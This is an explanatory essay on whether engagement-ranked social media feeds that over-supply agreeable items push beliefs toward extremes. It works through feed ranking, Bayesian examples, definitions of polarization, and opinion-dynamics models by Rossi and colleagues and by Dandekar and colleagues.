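# How feeds that favour agreeable items can push beliefs toward extremes

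## Agreeable items, belief balance and what "more extreme" means

A recommender is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as posts on Facebook and X, videos on YouTube or articles in a news app. On the large platforms, it chooses items mainly by predicting engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time that the platform can record. Many people worry that such a system makes beliefs more extreme. If people engage more with items that take their side, the recommender will show them more of those items. They may then become more certain of their side and engage even more one-sidedly.

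The worry is older than today's feeds. In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that readers who could personalise their news would screen out views they disliked, and that like-minded people talking mostly to one another would become more extreme. In Sunstein's account, readers did most of the filtering. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser described search engines and social networks that did it for them, guessing each user's tastes from past clicks and leaving out the rest. Users had not asked for this and could not see it happen. The phrase became popular and its meaning became less precise. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 articles and found that writers on social media often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably.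 They use "filter bubble" only for one person whose items conform to that person's preferences or beliefs, and "echo chamber" for a group setting that reinforces its members' opinions.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

No platform can score every post for every user in the time it takes an app to open, so the first step is a rough cut, which engineers call candidate generation. It reduces everything available to a few hundred posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code of its "For You" feed describes two pools of candidates: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the platform that resemble what the user has engaged with before. To search the second pool, the software turns the user's history into one list of numbers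 and each post into another, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

Prediction comes next. For each remaining post, X's model estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. A single formula combines them:

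Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The system gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and shows the top ones. Facebook's feed works in much the same way. Meta, which owns Facebook, says that more than 100 prediction models draw on thousands of signals to produce one "relevance score" per post. Some of the models use survey answers on whether a post was worth the user's time, so the score depends mainly, but not entirely, on engagement. YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time.

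Whatever the user does next becomes data for the next ranking. Meta counts likes, comments and reshares as explicit signals and viewing as an implicit one. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, it also uses recent follows, likes and engagement to choose posts from strangers. By an estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates data about their response to more than half a million videos. Most large recommenders use such records to work out how people similar to the user engaged with posts similar to the one being ranked.

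A feed's model could pick up left and right from who liked what, without being given any information about politics. An older technique called matrix factorization similarly recovers groupings that work like film genres from nothing but a large table of ratings. The feed's predictions are also much weaker than their reputation suggests. The same essay reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. A ranking shifts the odds of what a person reads across thousands of items, and any effect on belief has to come through that shift.

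### Agreeable items, and who picks them

An agreeable item is one that supports the side of an issue a person already leans toward. Agreeable-item bias is a recommender's tendency to show a larger share of such items than a stated baseline feed would. The term describes what studies call congenial, pro-attitudinal or like-minded selection, and implies nothing about anyone's intentions.

Ranking by engagement does not guarantee a bias toward agreeable items. Suppose X's formula used these invented weights, with 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a block. An agreeable post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and practically no chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post from the other side with a 2% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a block scores 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.12, so the agreeable post ranks higher. If the weight on replies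 is doubled, the scores become 0.30 and 0.42, and the opposing post ranks higher, because people also reply to things that annoy them. Whether a feed over-supplies agreeable items depends on which actions it rewards and how its users behave, and we can only find out by measuring it.

Selective exposure is a person's own preference for agreeable items, and it operates with or without a recommender. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of mathematical models of opinion change, name selective exposure and algorithmic curation as two separate routes to an echo chamber. In principle, arithmetic can separate their effects. Suppose a feed has six agreeable items and four opposing ones, and the reader opens half of the agreeable items and a quarter of the opposing ones. The reader then opens three agreeable items and one opposing item, so 75% of what they read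 is agreeable. With five of each in the feed, the same habits would have produced 67%. The reader's habits therefore account for about 17 of the 25 percentage points above an even split, and the recommender accounts for about 8.

In real feeds, the recommender's influence is harder to separate from the reader's, since the recommender learned to show six agreeable items from what the reader opened last month. For this reason, the Knight essay objects to choosing between "the algorithm pushes people down rabbit holes" and "that is just how people behave", and treats such patterns as the product of both the algorithm and people's behaviour. That seems right as a description of the whole loop, but an experiment can still show what would change if the platform altered the ranking and the people stayed as they are.

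### Three links, three comparisons

For feeds to push beliefs toward extremes, the recommender has to over-supply agreeable items, people's beliefs have to move toward what they see, and those shifts have to build up over time. Evidence for one step does little to support the others.

Over-supply is a property of a feed, and its size depends on the baseline. Suppose a user follows mostly like-minded accounts. Their chronological feed, which shows only posts from those accounts, newest first, is 80% agreeable, and their ranked feed is 85% agreeable. The recommender has added 5 percentage points to the chronological feed's share. If the baseline is instead a feed balanced half and half, the over-supply is 35 points, though most of that comes from the user's own decisions about whom to follow. Both figures are correct, so studies that use different baselines can report different amounts of over-supply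 without contradicting each other.

To measure persuasion, researchers need to give comparable groups different mixes of items, preferably by random assignment, and measure their opinions afterwards. The baseline here is the other group's feed, so the result depends on how far apart the two feeds are. An experiment that compares an all-agreeable feed with a balanced one tests a far larger difference than the 5 points in the example above. Even if it finds an effect, the recommender's actual contribution could be slight. If it finds none, a small real difference is unlikely to do much over the same period, though it might over a longer one.

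The remaining question is whether the effects accumulate, and a single measurement is of little use in answering it. The effect of one week's feed might fade by the next week, level off or compound. Even with a fixed mix, the effect could compound if each item adds a little. The stronger version of the worry adds a feedback loop, in which changes in people's beliefs change what they click on, and those clicks change the mix. The suitable comparison is a group whose mix stays fixed over the same period, with several measurements. Without such a group, a shift in everybody's opinions caused by an election campaign or a war could be mistaken for an effect of the feed.

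Some of the available methods suit some of these links better than others. Pappalardo and colleagues divide the literature into observational and controlled studies, each using either real or simulated data. Large-scale observation of real users can show what feeds contain, but separating cause from coincidence is difficult. Random assignment addresses that problem, but people in the comparison group still read and answer posts by people in the treated group, so the recommender affects them indirectly. Simulations can run the loop for any length of time, but their assumptions may not hold.

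In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn from ranked feeds what spreads, which gradually changes what there is to read. If so, a chronological feed on the same platform already contains many posts written with the ranked feed in mind, and even a well-run experiment comparing the two feeds would miss that part of the ranked feed's influence.

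### Ten items and a reader at 60%

A person's belief balance is the weight of the considerations they hold for one side of an issue minus the weight of those for the other. A small calculation shows how quickly a lopsided feed could widen this gap, and under what assumptions about the reader.

Let the reader be 60% confident of some claim. The odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each item for the claim multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each item against it divides them by 1.5. After f items for and a items against,

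odds = 1.5 × 1.5^(f − a)

Ten items that split 5 to 5 cancel out and leave the reader at 60%. A split of 7 to 3 leaves four more items for than against, so the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and confidence rises to about 88%. At 9 to 1, the odds are 1.5⁹, or about 38, and confidence is about 97%. The articles in all three feeds could be equally accurate and well argued, with only the mix differing.

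The belief balance, counted in items, starts at 1 because the reader's initial lean is worth one item. It rises to 5 after the 7-to-3 feed, or to 9 after the 9-to-1 feed. A second batch of ten items at 7 to 3 would also bring it to 9, so two mildly tilted days move the balance as far as one heavily tilted day. Each mildly tilted day adds four items to the balance, but the first raises the reader's confidence by 28 percentage points and the second by only 9. A survey that asks for confidence in percent could therefore show a shrinking effect while the balance grows at a steady rate.

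All of this assumes that the reader treats the ten items as a fair sample of what there is to read. A reader who knows how the feed selected them should not do so. Suppose the recommender always shows seven agreeable items and three opposing ones, whatever the facts are. The 7-to-3 split would then appear whether the claim was true or false, so it is not evidence either way. If the items contain no information beyond which side they take, the reader's belief should stay at 60%.

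If the filter removes only some opposing items, readers should discount supporting items only partly. The multiplier of 1.5 fits a world in which 60% of all items support the claim if it is true and 40% support it if it is false. If the recommender drops half of the opposing items, the feed has 60 supporting items for every 20 opposing ones when the claim is true, so 75% of it is supportive. When the claim is false, the feed has 40 for every 30, or 57.1%. A supporting item in the feed is then only 75/57.1 ≈ 1.31 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while an opposing item should divide the odds by about 1.71.

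| Split of ten items | Reader who takes the items as a fair sample | Reader who knows the recommender fixed the split | Reader who knows it dropped half the opposing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 5 against | 60% | 60% | 28% |
| 7 for, 3 against | 88% | 60% | 67% |
| 9 for, 1 against | 97% | 60% | 91% |

The first entry in the last column looks odd. An even split from a filter that favours agreeable items is evidence against the claim, because opposing items must have outnumbered agreeable ones before filtering.

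The calculation also assumes independence, since multiplying by 1.5 seven times makes sense only if the seven agreeable items are separate pieces of evidence. If all seven rewrite a single agency report and the three opposing items rest on separate sources, the correct count is one against three. The odds are then 1.5 × 1.5^(−2) ≈ 0.67, and confidence falls to 40%, whereas the same feed took the trusting reader to 88%. Engagement ranking makes this kind of repetition likely because it favours posts similar to ones the user liked.

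So the tilt in the feed and the reader's failure to correct for it together produce the rise to 88%, and neither is enough alone. Readers may also depart from the arithmetic in another way, by giving more weight to evidence for their own view than to evidence against it. With this habit, called biased assimilation, even a balanced feed would widen the belief balance.

### "More extreme" in four senses

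The reader whose confidence in a claim rises from 60% to 97% has become more extreme in the sense of being further from the 50% midpoint. But the claim itself may be moderate, so the reader can be nearly certain of it without holding a radical position. One reader's change also doesn't show how beliefs change across a population. Studies of feeds measure at least four population-level outcomes, and headline writers tend to call all of them polarization.

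Opinion extremity is how far a person's opinion is from the neutral midpoint of the scale. Ideological polarization is growing distance between people's positions. Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people regard their own political side and the other, usually measured on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. In the fourth outcome, everyone's opinion shifts in the same direction. An example with four people on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral, is enough to distinguish these outcomes. Two people start on the low side, at 3 and 4, and two on the high side, at 6 and 7.

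| What happens | Positions | Average position | Average distance from 5 | Gap between the two sides | Thermometer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 30 |
| Each side moves outward by 2 | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 5 | 3.5 | 7 | 30 |
| Everyone moves up by 2 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Everyone ends at 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Opinions stay, feelings cool | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 50 |

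Concerns about feeds are usually about the second row, where extremity and ideological polarization rise together, but they don't have to. If everyone moves up by two points, the person who began at 3 reaches neutral, the person who began at 7 moves further from it, and the gap between them stays the same. If everyone ends at 10, extremity is as high as the scale allows but there is no polarization, a state Starnini and colleagues call "extreme consensus". They attribute some of the confusion to a difference between disciplines. Psychologists use "group polarization" when the members of a group become more extreme together, while political scientists mostly use "polarization" for differences between people.

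Even ideological polarization has no single agreed measure. Researchers agree that it is lowest when everyone holds the same opinion and highest when two equal groups sit at opposite ends of the scale. Between those points, one measure may depend on how spread out opinions are and another on how clearly they divide into two groups, so the two can rank the same pair of societies differently. Affective polarization is even less closely tied to how extreme beliefs are, because it rests on group identity and can grow without anyone changing their view on any policy.

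A study that reports "no effect on polarization" may therefore have found considerable movement in beliefs. *The political effects of X's feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026) reports that when researchers switched X users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed in 2023, the users' political opinions became more conservative, with no significant change in affective polarization. This result resembles the third row of the table more than the second.

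## One reader and a recommender with two kinds of article

Experiments on live platforms last weeks or months, but a mathematical model can run the feedback loop until nothing changes. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) reduces the loop to one reader, one issue and two kinds of article, for and against. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and several later modellers have started from it.

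### The reader's rule and the recommender's rule

The reader's opinion, o, is a number between −1 (entirely against some proposal) and +1 (entirely for it), with 0 as neutral. Every article has a position, p, which is either +1 or −1. At each step the recommender shows one article, and the reader's opinion becomes

o(t+1) = α·o₀ + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

Here o(t) is the reader's opinion just before the article appears, p(t) is the article's position, and o₀ is the opinion the reader arrived with. The weights α, β and γ are never negative and add up to 1, so the new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion, the current one and the article's position. A large α pulls the reader back toward their original opinion, a large β makes them slow to change, and a large γ gives each article more influence.

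In the example that Rossi and colleagues simulate, α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15 and o₀ = 0.30, so the reader begins mildly in favour. One supporting article moves their opinion from 0.30 to 0.405, while one opposing article would move it to 0.105. Both kinds of article carry the same weight, γ, so the opposing article causes the bigger move only because it is further from the reader's opinion.

The reader also decides whether to click, with probability

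½ + o·p/2

At 0.30, the reader has a 65% chance of clicking on a supporting article and a 35% chance of clicking on an opposing one. Rossi and colleagues deliberately gave the click itself no effect on the opinion. In their model, seeing the headline is enough to persuade. Their reader prefers agreeable articles but learns equally from both kinds, with no biased assimilation. The preference can affect the opinion only by changing what the recommender shows next, so any distortion comes from selection.

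The recommender can't observe the reader's opinion, so it counts how often it has shown each position and how often the reader clicked on it. It first shows one article of each kind, in random order. After that, it shows the position with the higher click rate with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, choosing at random if the rates are tied. With ε = 0.05, the leading position gets 95% of the feed. The remaining 5% is exploration, which lets the recommender detect changes in the reader's taste. It doesn't take into account how today's article will affect tomorrow's clicks.

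### Where the opinion settles

Suppose the supporting side takes the lead and keeps it. The average position in the feed is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. Individual articles still push the opinion up and down, but its average eventually stops moving, and at that point

o = α·o₀ + β·o + γ(1 − 2ε)

Since 1 − β = α + γ, the long-run opinion is

o₊ = [α·o₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

If the opposing side leads instead, the average position is −(1 − 2ε), and the same steps give

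o₋ = [α·o₀ − γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

The gap between the two outcomes is 2γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ), which does not depend on the reader's original opinion. None of these results include β, because it affects how fast the reader's opinion settles but not its final value.

The click rate follows from the mix. With the supporting side ahead, it is

(1 − ε)(1 + o₊)/2 + ε(1 − o₊)/2 = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)·o₊

and with the opposing side ahead it is ½ − ½(1 − 2ε)·o₋. For the reader who starts at 0.30, the results are:

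| Feed | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% supporting | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 95% opposing | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| Random, half and half | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On a feed that favours their own side, the reader ends up twice as far from neutral as they began. Two such readers, starting at 0.30 and −0.30, would move from 0.60 apart to 1.20 apart, so ideological polarization doubles too. The size of the recommender's effect again depends on the baseline. The reader ends up 0.30 from their starting point but 0.45 from where a random feed would have left them, because a random feed averages 0 and draws people towards neutral.

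Whether a reader becomes more extreme depends on surprisingly little. Subtracting o₀ from o₊ gives

o₊ − o₀ = [γ/(α + γ)] × (1 − 2ε − o₀)

If articles have any influence, a reader on the favoured side ends more extreme than they began exactly when their starting opinion o₀ is below 1 − 2ε, which is 0.90 in this example. The feed pulls readers towards its average position, so those milder than the feed move outwards and those more extreme move inwards. Someone who began at 0.96 would settle at 0.93.

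Each article closes 30% of the remaining distance on average, so about 97% of the shift has happened after ten articles. Once one side has a secure lead, the reader's clicks no longer change the mix, and a printed newspaper with the same 95-to-5 split would move the reader just as far. The feedback loop in this model determines which side leads and keeps it there, but it does not make the reader's beliefs grow more extreme indefinitely.

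The change in the reader's opinion raises the click rate. If the opinion had stayed at 0.30, the click rate for the 95% supporting feed would have been 0.635. Half of the rise from 0.50 to 0.77 therefore comes from matching the reader's existing taste, and the other half comes from the change in opinion.

### How early clicks can pick the wrong side

The reader who starts at 0.30 might end at −0.30 because the recommender begins with little information. After the first two articles, there is a 41% chance that the supporting side leads, a 13% chance that the opposing side leads and a 46% chance of a tie. The opposing side leads when the reader happens to click on the opposing article and skip the supporting one.

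The opposing side then has one click from one showing, and the supporting side has no clicks from one showing. The recommender now shows a supporting article only about once in twenty, and the supporting side cannot catch up until the reader clicks on one. By then the reader's opinion has usually fallen close to −0.30. At that opinion, the reader clicks on 65% of opposing articles and 35% of supporting ones, so the record that arose by chance now reflects their taste accurately.

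This lock-in is a strong tendency but not a certainty. Rossi and colleagues show one run in which opposing articles dominated at first but supporting articles later took over. The formulas for o₊ and o₋ apply while one side keeps its lead.

For the wrong side to keep its lead, it has to drag the reader past neutral, because a reader who stays above 0 will go on clicking more often on supporting articles and the record will correct itself. Setting o₋ below 0 gives the condition

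o₀ < (γ/α)(1 − 2ε)

When α and γ are equal, the limit is 0.90, and almost any supporter could end up on the other side. If α is 0.20 and γ is 0.10, the limit falls to 0.45. Rossi and colleagues tested this case by running 1,000 simulations of 5,000 articles each for every starting opinion. The runs switched from two possible outcomes to one at starting opinions very close to the predicted limits.

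A wrong-side lock-in does not always make a reader more extreme. The reader who goes from 0.30 to −0.30 is as far from neutral as before. With the same weights, a reader who started closer to neutral would end up more extreme, on the opposite side, while one who started further out would end up milder. After a wrong-side lock-in, whether the feed counts as agreeable also depends on when auditors ask for the reader's views. A feed of 95% opposing articles is disagreeable by the reader's original opinion but agreeable by their later one.

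Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, studied lock-in across a whole population, using the same rule for opinions but allowing items of any stance. In one version, the recommender picks each user's first item at random and never explores again, so each user keeps receiving the stance of their first item. Users with almost no attachment to their original opinions end up close to that stance. If the first items' stances are also distributed like the original opinions, a poll would find no change in the distribution of opinions, even though a typical user has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations.

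### What randomness costs

Raising ε makes the feed more random and the reader less extreme, but reduces clicks. The next table uses the same reader and assumes that the supporting side leads.

| Supporting share of the feed | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.770 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.720 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.635 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.545 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.500 |

At 65%, the reader ends where they began. At that point o₋ has also risen to 0, so the opposing side can no longer hold a lead.

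The cost is uneven. Going from 95% to 90% moves the opinion by only 0.05 and costs 5 percentage points of clicks. Going from 65% to 50% moves it by 0.15 and costs 4.5 points. Randomness reduces clicks in two ways: the feed matches the reader less well, and the milder reader it leaves behind has weaker preferences to match. If D is the distance between the reader's long-run opinion and the one a random feed would produce, the gain in clicks over the random feed is

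½(α/γ)·o₀·D + ½[(α + γ)/γ]·D²

For this reader, that is 0.15D + D². The formula does not include the randomness setting ε, so the trade-off between clicks and distortion depends only on the reader. Because of the squared term, a platform that starts with a highly personalised feed loses the most clicks from the first small reduction in distortion, which gives it little commercial reason to start.

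Frasca later worked with two other colleagues on a version with a more extreme outcome. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems through feedback. In its example, opinions run from 0 to 1, and each item moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards the item's position. The recommender measures the opinion directly and shows an item at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everybody else. Nothing pulls users back to their first opinion, so someone who starts at 0.51 goes all the way to 1 and someone who starts at 0.49 goes to 0. Rossi and colleagues' formula gives the same result if α and ε are both zero.

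De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate a remedy in which some recommendations are replaced with items drawn at random from the entire scale. When they did this for 20% of items, opinions fluctuated without reaching the ends of the scale, and the gap between two initially similar groups was smaller. They also ran 200 simulations of 100 users over 30 steps and found that more diversity reduced both polarization and engagement.

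Making 20% of the items random has only a weak effect, though. For a reader who stays above the midpoint, the average item is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and the opinion settles around that value. This corresponds to 0.80 on Rossi and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1. With their anchor to the first opinion, the same share of random items leaves the reader at 0.55. In these examples, attachment to the original opinion restrains readers more than the random items do.

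Random items are also a clumsy way to provide diversity, since many will not interest the user. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest guaranteeing each viewpoint a minimum amount of exposure, then choosing the items that best suit the user's other tastes. For example, the user might see the opposing case from a writer they already enjoy. This should lose fewer clicks than showing random items with the same mix of viewpoints.

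In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled a user's interest in individual items, which rises after a click and falls when the user ignores the item, with no anchor and no upper limit. More exploration usually slowed the drift towards extreme interest, but sometimes sped it up by helping the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Even a completely random feed eventually produced extremes, but slowly. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues favour a constantly growing supply of new items, which allows the system to limit how often it repeats any one of them.

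### The assumptions, one at a time

The reader becomes more extreme because the favoured articles are more extreme than the reader's own opinion, so the restriction to two kinds of article matters a great deal. If the articles were at +0.5 and −0.5, the reader who began at 0.30 would settle at 0.375, and only readers who began below 0.45 would become more extreme. A recommender that always found articles exactly matching the reader's opinion would not change it.

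Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, tested this with 500 simulated users over 1,000 steps. When the only available items were at the two extremes, users' opinions moved strongly towards them. When a single neutral item was added, it went viral and pulled most users towards the middle. With eleven or more stances, users could find items close to their own opinions, and their opinions changed little.

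But Davidson and Ye's recommender helped the neutral item, because it gave half its weight to what was popular among all users. When they reduced that weight in the version with eleven stances, polarization rose. A wider choice of items is therefore not enough to prevent polarization, which depends partly on whether the recommender promotes what everyone likes or what each person likes.

Rossi and colleagues call persuasion by headline alone a conservative assumption, arguing that the bias in opinions could only be stronger if people had to read an article for it to influence them. The assumption does understate how extreme the reader becomes, but it overstates how much of that extremity is due to the recommender. Suppose that the opinion changes only after a click. The reader on the 95% supporting feed then settles at about 0.64 instead of 0.60. On the random feed, a reader with opinion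 o clicks on supporting and opposing articles in proportions that average exactly o, so the articles they read no longer pull them towards neutral, and they remain at 0.30 on average. The difference between the two feeds therefore shrinks from 0.45 to about 0.34.

The fixed attachment to the first opinion has better empirical support than most of the model. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed it to describe how people influence one another. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's view that the Friedkin–Johnsen framework is the only one of its kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. Those experiments support the general form of the rule, but they do not show how strongly a headline in a feed influences a person compared with their original opinion.

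Only the ratio of γ to α affects where the reader settles. If both were a tenth as large, each article would have a tenth of the influence and the reader would need about ten times as many articles, but they would still end at 0.60. An experiment that finds a tiny effect per article therefore cannot rule out a large long-run effect unless it also measures how strongly people return to their earlier opinions.

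The anchor might not stay fixed over several years. If the reader came to regard 0.60 as their normal position, the same feed would next move them to 0.75, and after another adjustment to 0.825. Repeating this would bring them close to 0.90, the average position of the feed. The model's result that the shift soon levels off therefore depends on the reader's anchor staying where it started.

Readers also get information from sources other than the recommender. If a fifth of what the reader sees comes from the feed with 95% supporting articles and the rest is balanced, the reader settles at 0.24, which is milder than where they started. The feed has to supply more than a third of their information before it makes them more extreme. If the other sources lean towards the reader's side, with an average position of 0.30, the reader settles at 0.36 even when the feed supplies only a fifth.

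Friends are among those other sources, and they receive recommendations too. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) extends the model to connected users with opinions on several related topics. Its recommender weighs engagement against penalties for polarization and for moving people away from the opinions they would otherwise hold. The paper derives a condition that guarantees a well-behaved design. If the penalty for mismatch between item and opinion is left out, doubling the weight on engagement requires four times the combined penalties to preserve the guarantee. When the condition isn't met, the policy that scores best on the platform's objective can make opinions unstable, despite the anchors.

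The numbers are illustrative. Rossi and colleagues did not estimate α, β or γ from real readers, and a "step" does not correspond to any set length of time. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) took four related models of how people influence one another, fitted them to early waves of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later waves. All four failed, and most of the fitted models had "frozen", meaning that they predicted no change from one wave to the next.

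This does not refute Rossi and colleagues' model, which was not among the four. Moor-Smith and Carpentras also found, using artificial data, that when opinions change little, a forecast of no change can be more accurate than even the model that generated the data, because of that model's randomness. Each wave of the survey has different respondents, so the data could not reveal the kind of movement Lanzetti and colleagues describe, in which individuals change their minds but the overall distribution stays the same.

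## Which recommendation algorithms favour agreeable items

The recommender in Rossi and colleagues' model learns from one reader's clicks, whereas most real systems also learn from other people's choices. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013) compared three simple ways of doing this in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*. All three use the same records, but only some make a reader's choices more lopsided.

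### Three walks through a library

The records show which readers own which books. Half of the books are red and half are blue, representing the two sides of an issue, but the algorithms are not given the colours. A reader's opinion, x, is the share of red books in their collection. The algorithm suggests one book, and the reader accepts or rejects it. Dandekar and colleagues call the algorithm polarizing for a mostly red reader if the probability that an accepted book is red is greater than x, because accepted books then raise x on average. For a mostly blue reader, the colours are swapped.

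The algorithms all take random walks between books and their owners:

- SimpleSALSA picks one of the reader's books at random, then a random owner of that book, then a random book from that owner's collection. It suggests the book where this single walk ends.
- SimpleICF, a form of item-based collaborative filtering, also picks one of the reader's books at random. From that one book it makes a great many two-step walks, each to a random owner and on to one of the owner's books, and it suggests the book where most walks end.
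- SimplePPR, a relative of Google's PageRank, makes a great many three-step walks from the reader, with a fresh starting book each time, and suggests the book where most walks end.

Suppose Ann owns two red books and one blue one, so x is 2/3. Two books are new to her, one red and one blue. Nine other readers each own one of Ann's books and one of the new ones, as follows.

| Ann's book | Others who also own the new red book | Others who also own the new blue book |
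|---|---|---|
| First red | 2 | 1 |
| Second red | 2 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 2 |

This calculation ignores walks that lead back to a book Ann already has. A SimpleSALSA walk starts from a red book two times in three, and from there reaches the new red book with probability 2/3. It starts from the blue book one time in three, and from there reaches the new red book with probability 1/3. The chance of a red suggestion is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 56%.

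When SimpleICF starts from one of Ann's red books, it suggests the new red book, because twice as many walks end there as at the new blue book. When it starts from her blue book, it suggests the new blue one. Its suggestions are therefore red 67% of the time, which matches the share of her books that are red. SimplePPR pools the walks from all three of her books. Of these, 56% end at the new red book, so SimplePPR always suggests it.

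Whether an algorithm polarizes Ann also depends on which books she accepts. Dandekar and colleagues call readers unbiased if they accept red and blue books equally often, and biased if they accept a red book with probability x and a blue one with probability 1 − x. An algorithm polarizes Ann if the figure below is above 67%.

| Algorithm | Red share of accepted books, unbiased Ann | Red share of accepted books, biased Ann |
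|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 56% | 71% |
| SimpleICF | 67% | 80% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

Dandekar and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in a very large random library. SimplePPR always polarizes, while SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF do so only if the reader is biased. In such a library, SimpleSALSA suggests a red book with probability

x(½ + 2V) + (1 − x)(½ − 2V)

where V is the variance of the red share across all readers. Ann's example matches V = 1/12, the value for a population in which every red share from 0 to 1 is equally common. As V rises towards its maximum of 1/4, where everybody owns books of a single colour, the formula approaches x. SimpleSALSA therefore moderates readers less when the population is more divided.

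A weaker bias can also polarize Ann. Suppose she accepts red books with probability x^b and blue ones with probability (1 − x)^b, where b = 0 means no bias and b = 1 is the bias in the table. SimpleICF polarizes her at any b above 0, and SimpleSALSA does so once b exceeds about 0.68.

All three algorithms recommend agreeable items more often than a random draw from the library, which would be red half the time. Only SimplePPR recommends them more often than they appear in Ann's own collection, because it recommends an agreeable item every time even though only 56% of walks lead to one. Like SimplePPR, the feeds on X and Facebook show the top of a ranked list, although they show many posts rather than one.

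In a small library, a few readers' records can reverse SimplePPR's suggestion. If three more readers owned both Ann's blue book and the new blue one, SimplePPR would suggest the new blue book every time. The proof needs a library so large that differences between books of the same colour average out. It also covers only the next suggestion from a fixed set of records. Dandekar and colleagues left open what happens as accepted books change those records.

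### Like-minded company and biased readers

Dandekar and colleagues also asked whether people polarize simply by associating with others like themselves, a tendency called homophily. They started from a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. They measured disagreement as

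Σ (weight of connection) × (difference in opinion)²

added up over all connected pairs, and proved that averaging can never increase it, however strong the homophily.

If people adopt their neighbours' average opinion, homophily slows agreement but doesn't reverse it. Suppose two equal groups have opinions of 0.7 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and everyone has four neighbours in their own group for each one in the other. Averaging moves the higher group to (4 × 0.7 + 0.3)/5 = 0.62 and the lower one to 0.38, so the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.24. With 99 neighbours inside the group for each one outside, the gap still falls, but only to 0.392.

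The reader in Rossi and colleagues' model also averages, yet becomes more extreme. The articles in that model sit at the ends of the scale and never move. Even that reader's disagreement falls by Dandekar and colleagues' measure, because the reader ends up closer to most of the articles they read.

To get growing disagreement, Dandekar and colleagues added biased assimilation. They drew on a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people with opposing views the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides came away more extreme. In the model, a person with opinion x gives weight w to that opinion and consults sources whose average opinion is s. The new opinion is

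(w·x + x^b·s) / (w + x^b·s + (1 − x)^b·(1 − s))

The factor x^b discounts support for the position at 1, and (1 − x)^b discounts support for the position at 0, so people discount the side they disagree with more heavily. At b = 0 the rule is ordinary averaging. With w = 1 and evenly balanced sources, a person at 0.70 moves to 0.60 if b is 0, stays at 0.70 if b is 1, and moves to 0.73 if b is 2. Repeating the step leads to these outcomes for anyone who starts between 0 and 1:

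| Bias, b | Balanced sources (s = 0.5) | Sources 60% in favour (s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 0.50 | Settles at 0.60 |
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.50 | Settles at 0.69 |
| 1 | Stays at the starting opinion | Goes to 1 |
| 2 | Goes to 1 from above 0.50, to 0 from below | Goes to 1 from above 0.40, to 0 from below |

At b = 1, a 60–40 mix is enough to move people's beliefs to 1, including those of people who began against. A recommender would need to over-supply agreeable items only slightly to have a large effect on such people.

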